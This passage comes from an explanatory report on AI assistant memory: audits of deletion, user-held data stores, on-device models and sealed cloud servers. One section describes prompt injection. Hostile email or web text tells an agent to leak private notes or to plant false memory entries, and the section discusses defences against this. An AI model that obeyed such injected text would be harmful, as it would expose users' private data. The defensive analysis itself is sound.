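The most serious weakness is that the researchers asked their questions only 48 hours after deletion. OpenAI gives itself 30 days to destroy deleted chats, and another 30-day limit applies to deleting what it learned from chats when a user turns off the chat history setting. It also warns that changes to memory can take time to spread through its systems. ChatGPT's 17.8% is therefore good evidence that information stays in use for at least two days after a user deletes it, which could be a problem for someone who shares the account with a partner, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI missed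 its own deadline.

The Gemini result also suggests that timing matters. The researchers couldn't find the option to delete all memories, so they repeated the steps for deleting chats. Gemini's rate of correct answers after ordinary conversations still fell from 10.3% to zero. If those were the only steps they took, the extra time probably explains the drop.

Delayed deletion could also account for some of the gap between what ChatGPT showed users and what it could recall. The researchers deleted the chats and attributed whatever ChatGPT could still recall to stored memory, but some of it may have come from chats that OpenAI had hidden and was still using. That would suggest slow deletion rather than a hidden profile, and OpenAI would need a different remedy.

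For Replika, "complete deletion" probably left messages in place. According to Replika's *Can I delete my conversations*, users can't delete their whole message history without deleting the account. The audit gives deletion steps for the other four products but none for Replika. If the researchers could still question the account, its messages probably still existed too. In that case, the 15.4% reflects the lack of a way to delete the whole history while keeping the account, rather than a deletion feature that failed.

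Lucky guesses could inflate the count of stored attributes, because one right answer was enough. Someone with a one-in-five chance of guessing a marital status will get it right at least once in three tries 49% of the time. The paper describes no test on fresh accounts that had never received the invented details, which would have shown how often guesses succeed. But after ordinary conversations and full deletion, Gemini scored 0.0% and Claude 0.6% on the same questions about the same invented users. Guessing can't explain ChatGPT's 26.7% unless it guesses far more readily than Gemini and Claude do. Claude's 0.6% could easily be chance.

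The tests may also have added to memory. Each round of questions created new chats, so an assistant that answered correctly in one round might have found that answer in its history during a later one. The audit doesn't describe how the researchers prevented this.

The researchers tested only free accounts and two invented users, who can't represent the range of real ones. The figures describe the assistants as they worked in the summer of 2026, and Claude, Copilot and Gemini have changed since July.

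Given these caveats, the best-supported finding is that memory pages leave things out, since companies partly admit it and it appeared in all five products. The deletion results are strong for ChatGPT at 48 hours, unclear for Copilot and weak for Replika. Claude's results are close to what a working deletion system would produce, except after pasted text.

### What a provider would have to show

Outside researchers can see only what goes into an assistant and what comes out. When ChatGPT mentions ulcerative colitis after deletion, they can't tell whether the software retrieved it from a saved entry, a deleted chat or an old summary, or whether the model guessed. OpenAI could tell by checking the text its software placed in the context window. If the illness appears there, OpenAI can trace it to its source; otherwise, the model guessed or the detail came from its weights.

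To refute the audit, a provider would need to run the same questions on test accounts, including some that never received the invented details, and publish the difference in results. It would need to repeat the test after 7, 30 and 60 days, because a result that falls to the guessing rate by day 30 would show that deletion is slow but works. For the memory page, it would need to list everything it stores about a test account and let an independent auditor compare that list with what the page displays. A general assurance that the company deletes data on schedule wouldn't refute the findings, because they concern what the assistant says before the scheduled deletion.

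Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require that deleted information can no longer be retrieved or used in answers or actions. A company can meet that standard well before it has overwritten every copy, because it only has to stop its software from reading records marked as deleted. Google already promises something close to this when it says deleted data may no longer be used for personalisation. OpenAI makes a weaker promise, that a deleted chat will disappear from the user's view.

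European users can do a limited version of the check themselves using the GDPR's right of access. They can request a copy of their data before deleting anything and another after the provider's deadline has passed, then compare both with the memory page. This would not show what the assistant used in the first few days after deletion, and it depends on the provider giving a complete answer.

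## Keeping the data in a store the user holds

Users can't check what a provider still holds about them, because the record is on the provider's servers. A personal data store keeps the record in storage the user controls, and an assistant can read only what the user allows. The European Commission has encouraged such stores since at least 2020 because they could give people a clearer view of how others use their data.

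Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020), in *Personal information management systems*, describe some stores that run on cloud servers and others that come as a physical box. In both cases, software acting for the user controls which data come in, which programs may compute with them and what may leave.

### From permission to revocation

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes the parts that a store for AI memory would need. It came out of a March 2026 workshop that Stanford organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division. The store is a design rather than a finished product, but the wedding request shows how its parts would work together.

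The store holds short entries in ordinary language, such as "Has an ulcer and prefers mild food". Each entry has a date, a source, a category and a certainty rating.

When the user connects an assistant, the store's software asks which categories the assistant may read and for how long. The user might allow food and travel until the day after the wedding, and refuse health and money. The software then gives the assistant a token, a secret code that stands for exactly those permissions.

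To find a restaurant, the assistant sends the store a search together with its token. The software checks the token, picks out the relevant entries and removes details the search doesn't need. The assistant might receive "prefers mild food" and "some dishes without raw fish" but not the ulcer or the pregnancy. If it later wants to note that the family liked the risotto, it needs permission to add entries as well as to read them.

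The software records each exchange in a log that allows additions but no changes, so the user can look up which assistant read which entry and when. The user can end access by cancelling the token, which makes the assistant's next request fail but does not take back anything the assistant has already read.

### Solid pods

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, started the Solid project at MIT, and its first release came in 2016. He also formed a company, Inrupt, to build commercial services on Solid. A personal data store in Solid is called a pod. According to Akamai's *An Overview of the Solid Data Protocol*, a person can have several pods and keep them on a computer, a phone or a cloud server.

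Under the Solid Project's *Solid Protocol*, every item in a pod, the user's data store, has its own web address and can have its own access rule. An application requests an item much as a browser requests a page, and the server refuses if the item is protected and the application lacks valid credentials. The specification distinguishes reading, writing and appending, which allows an application to add data but not remove it. With permission to append, a caterer's software could add a menu to a wedding folder but not delete the guest list.

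Some edits depend on a condition, such as "if this list mentions shellfish, add a warning". A program could learn what the list contains by seeing whether such an edit succeeds, so servers must treat the edit as a read as well as a write.

The rules apply to whole items, so an assistant that needs the number of guests from a document about family dinners also gets the ulcer and the pregnancy mentioned in it. The user can split the document, but then has to guess in advance how each fact might be useful. Stanford HAI notes that pods offer limited support for setting permissions in ordinary language, such as "share what a restaurant needs to know".

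Because pods separate storage from applications, any application that follows the rules can work with any pod its owner opens to it. *OpenAI's Memory Trap* (Bruce, 2025) therefore recommends Solid as the alternative to ChatGPT's memory. Bruce is chief executive of Inrupt and so has a product to sell, which the essay describes as built on open standards from the W3C, the main standards body for the web. Solid does build on several W3C standards, but the Solid Protocol is not one itself. *Solid Technical Reports* (Solid Project) lists it as a draft, version 0.11.

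### Answers in place of raw data

Researchers at MIT built openPDS, a store for phone metadata such as locations and call logs. Its SafeAnswers method can release a conclusion drawn from the data without releasing the records behind it (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014, *openPDS*). A service supplies a small program, which the user installs in the store. The program reads the raw data inside a sandbox that restricts what it can access, and sends back only its result.

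In one example, a music service uses a program to choose the next song. The program reads the user's data inside the store and returns the name of a song. The store's software checks the answer and passes it to the service, which never receives the data. Before installing the program, the user sees which data it will read and examples of the answers it can give.

The method can also cover many people at once. A company that wants to send coupons could ask how many of its customers are near a certain shop. Each customer's store would compute a yes or no answer, and the stores would combine their answers cryptographically so that the company learns only the total.

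de Montjoye and colleagues tried openPDS in two field studies. One followed people with post-traumatic stress or depression, and a comparison group, through their phones for a month. The other, still running when they published, involved 70 young parents in and around Trento. In focus groups, participants rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 out of 5 on average and the importance of being able to delete data at 4.1. These were volunteers who had agreed to take part, so their comfort says little about the general public.

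A program can learn a lot about a user from many small answers. If it may ask whether the user's income is above a given figure, each answer lets it halve the possible range, so ten answers narrow an income between €0 and €102,400 to a band of €100. Several programs could also pool their answers. The researchers suggest limiting questions, adding random error to answers and watching for sudden changes, such as an app that begins to ask for the user's location every minute. None of these is a complete solution. Random error makes answers less useful, and even a refusal can reveal something. A store that holds only one person's data also can't easily tell whether an answer is common enough to be harmless.

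SafeAnswers works best when a service always asks the same kind of question. A caterer's program could return a list of dishes to avoid without naming an illness. But people ask an assistant for almost anything, and nobody can write a program in advance for every request. To answer open-ended questions from the user's notes without releasing them, the store would need its own language model.

### The Human Context Protocol

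In *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, Shah, South and colleagues (2025) propose a layer of preferences that belongs to the user and works with any assistant. The user states these preferences in ordinary language, whereas most services infer preferences from behaviour.

The protocol puts a server between the assistants and whatever software holds the memory. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol*, the server gives the assistant's model three tools, which define how the preferences are organised, search them and update them. For the wedding dinner, a model could learn that there is a food category, search it for preferences relevant to a large family meal and find "prefers mild food". The tools stay the same whether the memory is a simple list or a database of embeddings, so the user could replace the assistant or the memory software without changing the other.

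Sharing a preference usually reveals less than sharing the fact behind it. For example, a restaurant search needs the user's preference for mild food, but not the fact that they have an ulcer. This doesn't work for every task, because an assistant that advises on painkillers needs the information about the ulcer.

Another version of the paper, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, adds strong authentication, so that only the assistant that received a permission can use it. Shah and colleagues have built a working prototype, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* lists an open-source demonstration. A prototype can show that the parts work together, but not whether the makers of popular assistants would connect to such a server or whether people would keep their preferences up to date.

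### Text files on the user's own computer

The simplest store is a folder of text files. Under *me.md*, a draft protocol, the user creates such a folder and writes things like "Keep things short" in it. An agent may read the parts that apply to its task, but it can only propose new entries, which wait in a separate folder until the user accepts or refuses them. Few people seem to have noticed the project, whose GitHub page showed only one star (similar to a bookmark).

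The general idea is more popular, at least among programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's computer and reads a text file of standing instructions there when it starts. In O'Reilly's *A home for personal context*, the programmer Duncan Davidson describes a year of giving such agents a folder of personal notes. The files were easy to read and move, but they were hard to get to on Davidson's phone, and agents running elsewhere could not reach them. Moving the notes to a web server solved that problem but made Davidson responsible for the server's security and backups.

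A third version, still a prototype, keeps the notes in Apple's iCloud and lets outside agents request selected parts. For Davidson, control means being able to inspect the notes, decide who may read or change them, see where each came from and take everything elsewhere, but it doesn't require the user to run the machines. This is a sensible definition for people who don't want to manage a server, but it can leave their notes on a company's machines. Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures*, point out that a user who rents a server from Amazon has more control than on Facebook, yet Amazon will still hand over the data if a court orders it to.

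The four designs differ most in what stops an assistant from reading too much.

| Design | What the assistant receives | What limits it | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Every item it has permission to read | A server that checks the rule for each item | Draft specification, with commercial services |
| openPDS | The result of a calculation | A sandbox, and the user's approval of each program | Research system with two field studies |
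| Human Context Protocol | Preferences that match its search | A server that checks the assistant's permissions | Prototype |
| Text files | Whatever the agent opens | Mostly the agent's own compliance | Draft protocols, and habits among programmers |

The *me.md* folder includes a policy file that sets out who may read what, but agents read the files directly, without a server to enforce it. Unless the operating system restricts it, a program that runs under the user's account can open the whole folder, even if the policy file forbids it.

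### What the user gains

In the FORGETMENOT audit, researchers found that ChatGPT had stored 67 invented details, but its memory page showed only 33 of them. A folder of text files has no such gap because the user and the agent read the same files. This holds only if the user also turns off the assistant's own memory, since otherwise the provider builds a second record.

Deletion also becomes simpler. Once the user removes the line about the ulcer, agents that open the file will no longer find it there. However, Davidson used Git, which records every change to a file, so a deleted line remains in its history. Backups and synchronised devices may also hold copies. The user can find and erase these copies without sending a request or waiting for a company's 30-day schedule.

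User-held stores also spread the risk. Someone who breaks into one family's store gets only that family's record, and a bankrupt AI company has no collection of profiles to sell. De Montjoye and colleagues suggest that attackers may find many different machines running different software harder to exploit than one central system, though they did not test this. The advantage shrinks if one hosting company runs most people's stores.

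Users can also change assistants without starting again, which matters for competition as well as convenience.

### What makes a store inspectable

A user who stores embeddings on their own computer controls the file, but can't read the numbers in it or correct a mistake by editing them. A thief with the right software might still recover part of the original text.

Stanford HAI handles this by keeping the entries as readable text and treating embeddings as an optional search index. The software has to compute the index only from the text and update it after every edit. Otherwise, the user could delete the line about the ulcer and leave its embedding behind.

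Readable text can still mislead if it doesn't show where it came from. "Has an ulcer" looks the same whether the user wrote it or an agent guessed it from a request for mild food. Stanford HAI therefore wants stores to keep users' own statements strictly separate from a model's inferences. Davidson would also have them record when someone noted a fact and when the fact was true. If the ulcer healed in August, the entry could record that and still show that the user had it in May. An agent planning a dinner in October could then ignore it.

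Users may also want to know who has read an entry. An ordinary folder doesn't record which agent opened which file or what it did with the contents, but designs that put a server in front of the data can log every request.

Finally, users have to trust the software that shows them all this, since few could audit its code themselves. Narayanan and colleagues argue that real control would require open code audited by independent experts, and that this conflicts with the silent automatic updates most people rely on.

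### Theft and loss

Malicious software running under the owner's account can read any file the owner can open without a password. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but not against a program that runs while the owner is working. The folder is also an unusually attractive target because it holds information about health, family and money in one place, and agents give better answers as it grows.

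Most households don't have the security teams that large providers employ. Narayanan and colleagues warn that users without expertise may misconfigure their software and create new vulnerabilities. They also note that users would have to manage backups. If the only copy is on a disk that fails, the user loses the whole record.

Defenders of user-held stores can reply that an attacker has to break into each store separately, which is less worthwhile than attacking a company with a hundred million profiles. Modern phones also keep apps out of one another's files by default, so a store inside a phone's protected storage is much safer than a folder on a desktop computer. Users can also reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping passwords and account numbers out of the store.

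These replies are convincing for someone with an up-to-date phone and automatic encrypted backups. But a large provider would probably protect the record against strangers better than an old laptop that a family shares, where any relative who uses the same account could also read a plain text file about the user's health.

### The burden of granting permissions

More control usually means more decisions. With ten services, six categories of data and separate permissions to read, propose, change and delete, a user would have 240 choices to make. Narayanan and colleagues predicted that this would overload people. Eight years later, Janssen and colleagues concluded that personal data stores help only to a limited extent because individuals still have to manage their own privacy.

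Designers can reduce the number of choices users face by letting one decision cover many cases. The note-taking app Bear, for example, lets users include or exclude notes by tag when they connect an agent, so one tag could keep all family notes away from a work assistant. In Stanford HAI's design, software selects the relevant entries for each request within the categories the user has allowed. This saves effort, but the software might wrongly select an entry about the cousin's pregnancy for a request about a menu. The user would learn of the mistake only by reading the log.

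Approving new entries may take little work. In Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT users with saved memories had about 32 each on average after three months or more of use, so approving each one before it was saved would have meant only about 32 prompts in that time. Newer systems that continually rewrite a summary would have to prompt users more often, and people who see frequent prompts tend to approve them without reading.

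Better permission prompts would not change the balance of power between a user and a service. If a popular assistant refused to work without access to the whole store, many users would grant it. Janssen and colleagues also describe how enthusiasts promote these stores to companies by arguing that people who feel in control are more willing to share. A store could therefore lead its user to disclose more than before, though with a clearer record of it.

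### Earlier stores and their low uptake

In the late 1990s, several companies offered to hold consumers' data and negotiate with businesses on their behalf. According to Narayanan and colleagues, nearly all the excitement had faded within five years, and ventures such as Lumeria and AllAdvantage had failed. The idea then returned under new names. In 2010 the British company Mydex published a white paper that repeated much of what Lumeria had argued a decade earlier.

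The researchers list several causes. A central service spreads its costs over many customers and can add a feature in days, while independent developers first have to agree on a standard. Users often have to install something, and people rarely choose a product for its privacy alone. They suggest the most common cause may have been that a design depended on companies or people who had no financial reason to take part. De Montjoye and colleagues add that users and services each wait for the other to adopt data stores first.

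Progress since then has been slow. In 2020 Janssen and colleagues described the technology as new but growing, and found that the platforms had no settled way to make money. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (2023) called adoption "lackluster". Stanford HAI attributes this to the difficulty of hosting a pod, the shortage of compatible services and the constant work of adding data.

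Davidson replies that earlier projects lacked mainstream demand and that AI agents now create it, because an assistant needs to know its user to be helpful. Stanford HAI argues that an assistant can collect preferences during ordinary conversation, so nobody has to fill in forms. These arguments explain why user-held stores might do better this time, but they also explain the popularity of provider-held memory such as ChatGPT's, which already collects context in conversation and requires no setup.

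A user-held store will therefore probably need an advantage other than privacy, as Narayanan and colleagues advised in 2012. The best one is probably a single memory that works with several assistants, since no provider has much reason to offer that. It would help people who use one assistant at work and another at home, but would do little for those who use only ChatGPT.

### Hostile text in web pages and email

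An agent that can read the user's files often reads web pages and email too. All of this reaches the model as text in one context window, and the model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's. An attacker can therefore send an email instructing the agent to include private notes in its reply. The danger is greatest when one agent can read private files, read strangers' text and send information out.

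A user might try to prevent this with a line such as "Ask me before you send anything to anyone", which appears in *me.md*'s sample file. But that line is also text in the context window, and a model that usually follows it may still obey a cleverly written email. A confirmation window that opens before any message leaves the computer is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Stanford HAI likewise wants software to enforce the limits rather than relying on voluntary compliance.

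Narrow permissions also limit the damage a hostile email can do. If an agent looking for the caterer's quote can read only the food category, the email can't make it reveal the user's salary from the store. This protection fails if the agent can also open the rest of the user's disk, as many agents that run on the user's computer can.

Attackers can also try to change a store. A web page might get an agent to record that the user always books through a certain site, and every later agent would then treat that as a fact. The proposal step in *me.md* lets the user reject such an entry, provided they read it. Stanford HAI says tests of memory systems should cover both kinds of attack.

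Provider-held memory has the same weakness. In the FORGETMENOT tests, Gemini put remembered details into emails with no attacker involved, though the researchers had written the prompts to draw those details out. Moving the record to the user's computer doesn't remove this risk, and can increase it if the agent gains access to more files.

### What a remote model has read has left the store

Most assistants run their models on a provider's servers. To use an entry from the store, such as "prefers mild food", the assistant has to send it there and place it in the context window. The provider then holds the entry as part of a conversation. Its own rules on retention and training apply, and a court could order it to disclose the conversation. If the user cancels the assistant's access the next day, the provider still has that copy. Narayanan and colleagues found this problem in almost every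 decentralised design they studied, because a user has no technical means of controlling data after sharing it.

The copies also accumulate. After a year of restaurant searches, holiday plans and letters to doctors, the provider's chat history may contain most of what is in the store. Dash and colleagues showed that software can rebuild something close to a saved profile from such a history. A user who wants the store to limit what the provider knows therefore also has to delete chats regularly or use a service that doesn't keep them.

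Running the agent on the user's own computer doesn't keep the data there if the model runs elsewhere. Claude Code and its instruction file are on the user's machine, but the model that reads the file normally runs on a server. Someone could keep every note about the ulcer on a home computer and still send all of them to Anthropic in the first minute of a session.

Sending only the relevant entries reduces the exposure, but something has to choose them. Stanford HAI reports that most memory systems in use rely on outside models to summarise, filter and retrieve memories. A remote model can't decide that the ulcer is irrelevant to a question about trains without first reading about the ulcer. Stanford HAI would prefer a small model on the user's device to do the sorting and call on a larger one only with the user's explicit permission. If the sorting isn't done on the device, the user can still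 read, correct and move the record, but the company whose model does the sorting sees every entry.

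## Running the model without exposing the data

An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer, so the provider never receives the user's notes. Another option is to send the notes to a server built so that even the company operating it can't read them. In both cases the model can use everything relevant, including the ulcer, so nobody has to strip details from the request first.

### How large a model fits on a phone

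A device has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs. The space they take is roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, needs about 4 GB of memory if each weight is stored at 4 bits. At 16 bits, a common format for releasing models, it needs 16 GB. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB even at 4 bits, which is more than phones have. Rounding to 4 bits also reduces accuracy somewhat, because each weight can take only 16 possible values before scaling.

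The model also needs working memory. For each token (a word or part of a word) that it has read, it stores numbers that it uses while writing the rest. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Reading forty emails of 500 tokens each to find the caterer's quote would take 20,000 × 131 kilobytes, or 2.6 GB, on top of the 4 GB for the weights. Together, that is more than half the memory of a 12 GB phone. Engineers can compress the working memory or have the model read fewer emails at a time, but either can make the answer worse.

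Memory also limits speed. A model of this kind reads nearly all its weights to write each token. If the phone's memory delivers 60 GB a second, a 4 GB model can't write more than 15 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. That is fast enough for someone reading the answer, but an agent that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies would keep the user waiting more than three minutes.

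*Sensitive Data Stays on Device for AI Analysis* (gHale, 2026) describes MemLLM, a technology from the South Korean university KAIST that does part of the model's work on retrieved documents inside the drive that stores them. The researchers intend it for medical records and financial documents, but assistants that use it are still in development.

### What local models do in 2026

In July 2026 Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B, a lightweight open model, for the chip in its Pixel phones. The model's name indicates about two billion parameters in active use, which take up roughly 1 GB at 4 bits each. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that, offline on a Pixel 10, the model can plan trips, suggest recipes, control smart home devices and carry out spoken commands on the phone.

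It is harder to say how far local models lag behind the strongest remote ones at an assistant's work. Well-known benchmarks test skills like mathematics and programming, and those scores don't show whether a model on a phone can pick the right quote out of forty emails. A fair test would give a local and a remote model the same mailbox and the same questions, but few such results exist. Companies' decisions about where to run each task offer some indirect evidence.

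According to Apple's privacy notice of 14 September 2026, an on-device model decides which notifications deserve priority, while a server creates an image from a description. For the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software, Apple uses graphics processors in Google's data centres, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Battery life and speed probably influence this division, as well as what the on-device model can do. Still, Apple promotes on-device processing, so it would be unlikely to rent another company's servers for work that an iPhone could do well.

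Long tasks are especially hard for a weaker model because its mistakes accumulate. Planning the wedding dinner might take ten steps, from finding the date to drafting an email. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes all ten about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%. A model can therefore seem nearly as good as a stronger one at single questions and still be much worse at long tasks.

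*Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes an agent that Perplexity, an AI search company, launched on 1 September. It starts a task with a powerful cloud model and hands the confidential parts to a smaller model on the user's Mac. If the user's opening request goes to the cloud model, anything confidential in it, such as a mention of an ulcer, is exposed before the handover. The local model's results can also reveal what it read, for example if it sends the cloud model an instruction to avoid spicy restaurants.

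### What a local model leaves exposed

A local assistant still has to use the internet for many requests. To find restaurants near Bologna that can seat forty people, it has to query a search engine or booking site, whose operator sees the query. The assistant can leave the ulcer out of a question about mild dishes, but the restaurant needs the date and party size.

The data also remain as vulnerable as the device, as they do in stores that users hold themselves. On 7 October 2026 Google announced AISeal, a protected environment for AI on Android phones. According to the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護* (2026), it protects personal data even if an attacker has compromised the phone's main operating system. That would stop some malicious software from reading the assistant's data directly, but it would not stop someone with the unlocked phone from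 asking the assistant about the family's health.

Users of a local model must also trust whoever supplies the software, because an update could make it send data back. Running the model locally mainly protects them from the provider's staff and business plans.

### How a sealed server receives a request

Ordinary encryption leaves a gap when the model runs on a server. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit, but a prompt sits in readable form in memory while a model processes it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, about the system the company introduced in 2024, describes how such text can leak without bad intent. An engineer might copy it while backing up a live server during an outage, or network equipment might log thousands of requests while someone looks for a fault.

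Confidential computing closes much of this gap by running software in protected hardware meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data. The user's device decides whether to trust a server by checking its attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. The wedding request would pass through these steps:

1. The phone asks the server for its attestation. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the fingerprint with a key whose origin the chip's maker can certify.
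2. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the request with a key that belongs to that server. The attestation has to cover this key too, or an impostor could pass on a genuine attestation and substitute its own key.
4. The protected part of the server decrypts the request, and the model reads about the ulcer. The hardware keeps the server's other software from reading that text.
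5. The server returns the answer in encrypted form and deletes the request.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an Intel processor encrypts the memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, and the link to NVIDIA's graphics processors carries only encrypted data. A graphics processor releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

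*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, reports that encrypting the link slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter model hardly at all. The larger model does far more computing for each piece of data that crosses the link, so encryption takes a smaller share of the time.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is harmless. A program that saved every prompt to a hidden file would pass if the phone's list of approved software included it, so outsiders need to be able to examine the code.

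A small company, sol pbc, makes an AI journal that normally runs a model on the user's computer. People whose computers are too old can pay to use the same model on a protected server. jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing* that the journal's open-source release contains the values it expects from the server, so the company can't change what the journal accepts without visibly shipping a new release to everyone. The journal also rejects processors with outdated firmware, the low-level software built into the chip. The company acknowledges that it still has gaps to close.

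### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built its first sealed servers from its own chips and left out the remote login and general logging that administrators normally use, so an engineer can't open a session during an outage and copy the data on a server. The keys that encrypt each server's data volume change at every restart, which makes anything left on it unreadable.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential proving that it comes from a legitimate device without showing which one. The phone encrypts the request for only a few of the servers, so someone who secretly controlled one server could read a small share of requests but could not direct a chosen person's requests to it.

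Phones send requests only to servers running software whose fingerprint appears in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when the related updates come out, if that is sooner. Outside researchers may therefore wait weeks to examine a version already handling requests. If Apple added a harmful feature, the log would preserve evidence of it, but researchers might not find it until after it had done damage.

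The security firm Trail of Bits considered Apple's design far better than many others, but the firm's *PCC* (2024) points out that the promise to retain nothing can hold only if Apple uses the servers just to answer requests. Any models trained there would retain something of the data.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, and it keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent makers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. But Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so the earliest users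 did not have all of them.

Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features* that iPhones now ask permission before AI features send data to Google's cloud. People can see from the prompt where their data will go, but few could judge from it how a sealed server differs from an ordinary one.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that follows a similar sequence. A relay hides the user's internet address, anonymous tokens replace the user's identity, administrators have no access to user data, and the servers discard the data when the session ends. The model runs on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and Google says their protections are comparable to those of standard protected processors.

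The two systems differ in how much the phone checks for itself. An iPhone checks the software of the machines that will process its request against the public log, then encrypts the request directly to them. A Pixel phone checks a server at the entrance to Google's system, and that server checks the ones behind it. In the 2025 version, Google compared the servers' attestations with its own internal reference values and gave a secret key to those that passed. Google published fingerprints of its server software from the start, but it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, though it planned to. Pixel users therefore had to rely on Google for more of the checking than iPhone users did on Apple.

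Google also commissioned an outside review. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security firm NCC Group found a weakness that could unmask users under certain conditions, and that Google rated the risk as low. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that by September 2026 Google had published an updated technical brief, the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof public record of its server software.

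Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent memory layer for Private AI Compute. Until now, the system has erased all context at the end of each task, so it could not support an assistant that uses information from earlier tasks. Each user would have an encrypted database in the cloud, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. When the assistant needed a stored note, such as one about the user's ulcer, a device would open an encrypted channel to a sealed server. The server would decrypt the note, answer the question, save anything new and encrypt the database again.

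If the design works as described, a user could have the same memory on their phone and laptop without giving Google a readable copy. Destroying the keys would also make any backups unreadable. A user who lost every device might lose the memory too, unless Google offered a recovery method, which could give an attacker another way in. The design also doesn't guarantee that users can see or correct their memory. Google has presented uses such as resuming a conversation on another device as possibilities, not current features.

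### Which assistants use sealed servers

Apple uses its system for features across the iPhone, iPad and Mac. On 14 September 2026 it released iOS 27 with a rebuilt Siri (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, called the company's most powerful cloud model "similar" in quality to Google's frontier Gemini models (Claims Journal, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026). If Apple's own assessment is roughly right, sealing a server no longer means accepting a much weaker model.

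Google's first uses were narrower. TechInformed lists Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions on the Pixel 10, and summaries in the Recorder app. The main Gemini app, ChatGPT and Claude all store chats that their providers can read, so as of December 2026 their users should assume ordinary cloud processing. The Canadian company Cohere began offering sealed processing to businesses in September and plans to open its serving software to auditors.

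Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in June that requests are "never stored", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Yet in a July version of *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, from before iOS 27, Apple said that it stored transcripts of Siri interactions and might review some of them, without linking them to the user's account. The safest reading is that Federighi's promise covers what the sealed servers process but may not cover everything Siri does. Apple may also record the approximate size of a request, the feature used and the time taken. Users can turn on a report that lists the requests their device has sent to the sealed servers.

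Providers have reasons not to seal their servers, because training on chats, selecting advertisements and reviewing answers all require readable text. So does the kind of safety review in which OpenAI's staff read threats of violence. A provider could run an automatic check inside the sealed server, but a person couldn't read the conversation unless the provider gave them access. This restriction helps the cousin, who can't change any setting. If the sealed server works as designed, the provider can't train on the message about the pregnancy, whatever the user has chosen.

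### Attacks by people with access to the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on protected servers that requires physical access. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, they attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from the current protections of both Intel and AMD. Two similar attacks published shortly before had worked only on an older type of memory.

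The researchers also obtained keys that sign attestations, including some they could use to undermine the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected. This is worse than reading the memory of a single server, because a phone relies on the attestation to decide where to send its data.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but offers no fix, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope for the product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

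Schneier's objection is convincing for a user who wants protection from the provider. The provider that the hardware is meant to keep out often owns the building where the hardware stands, or rents it from another company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that chip makers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep overhead very low, and concludes that customers must still trust the cloud company to guard its machines.

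The danger to any one family is probably small, because an attacker would need to get into a data centre and tamper with a server undetected. Large providers guard against this, but a small hosting firm may do so less well. Tampering would be easier for an insider, or for a government that could compel the operator to cooperate.

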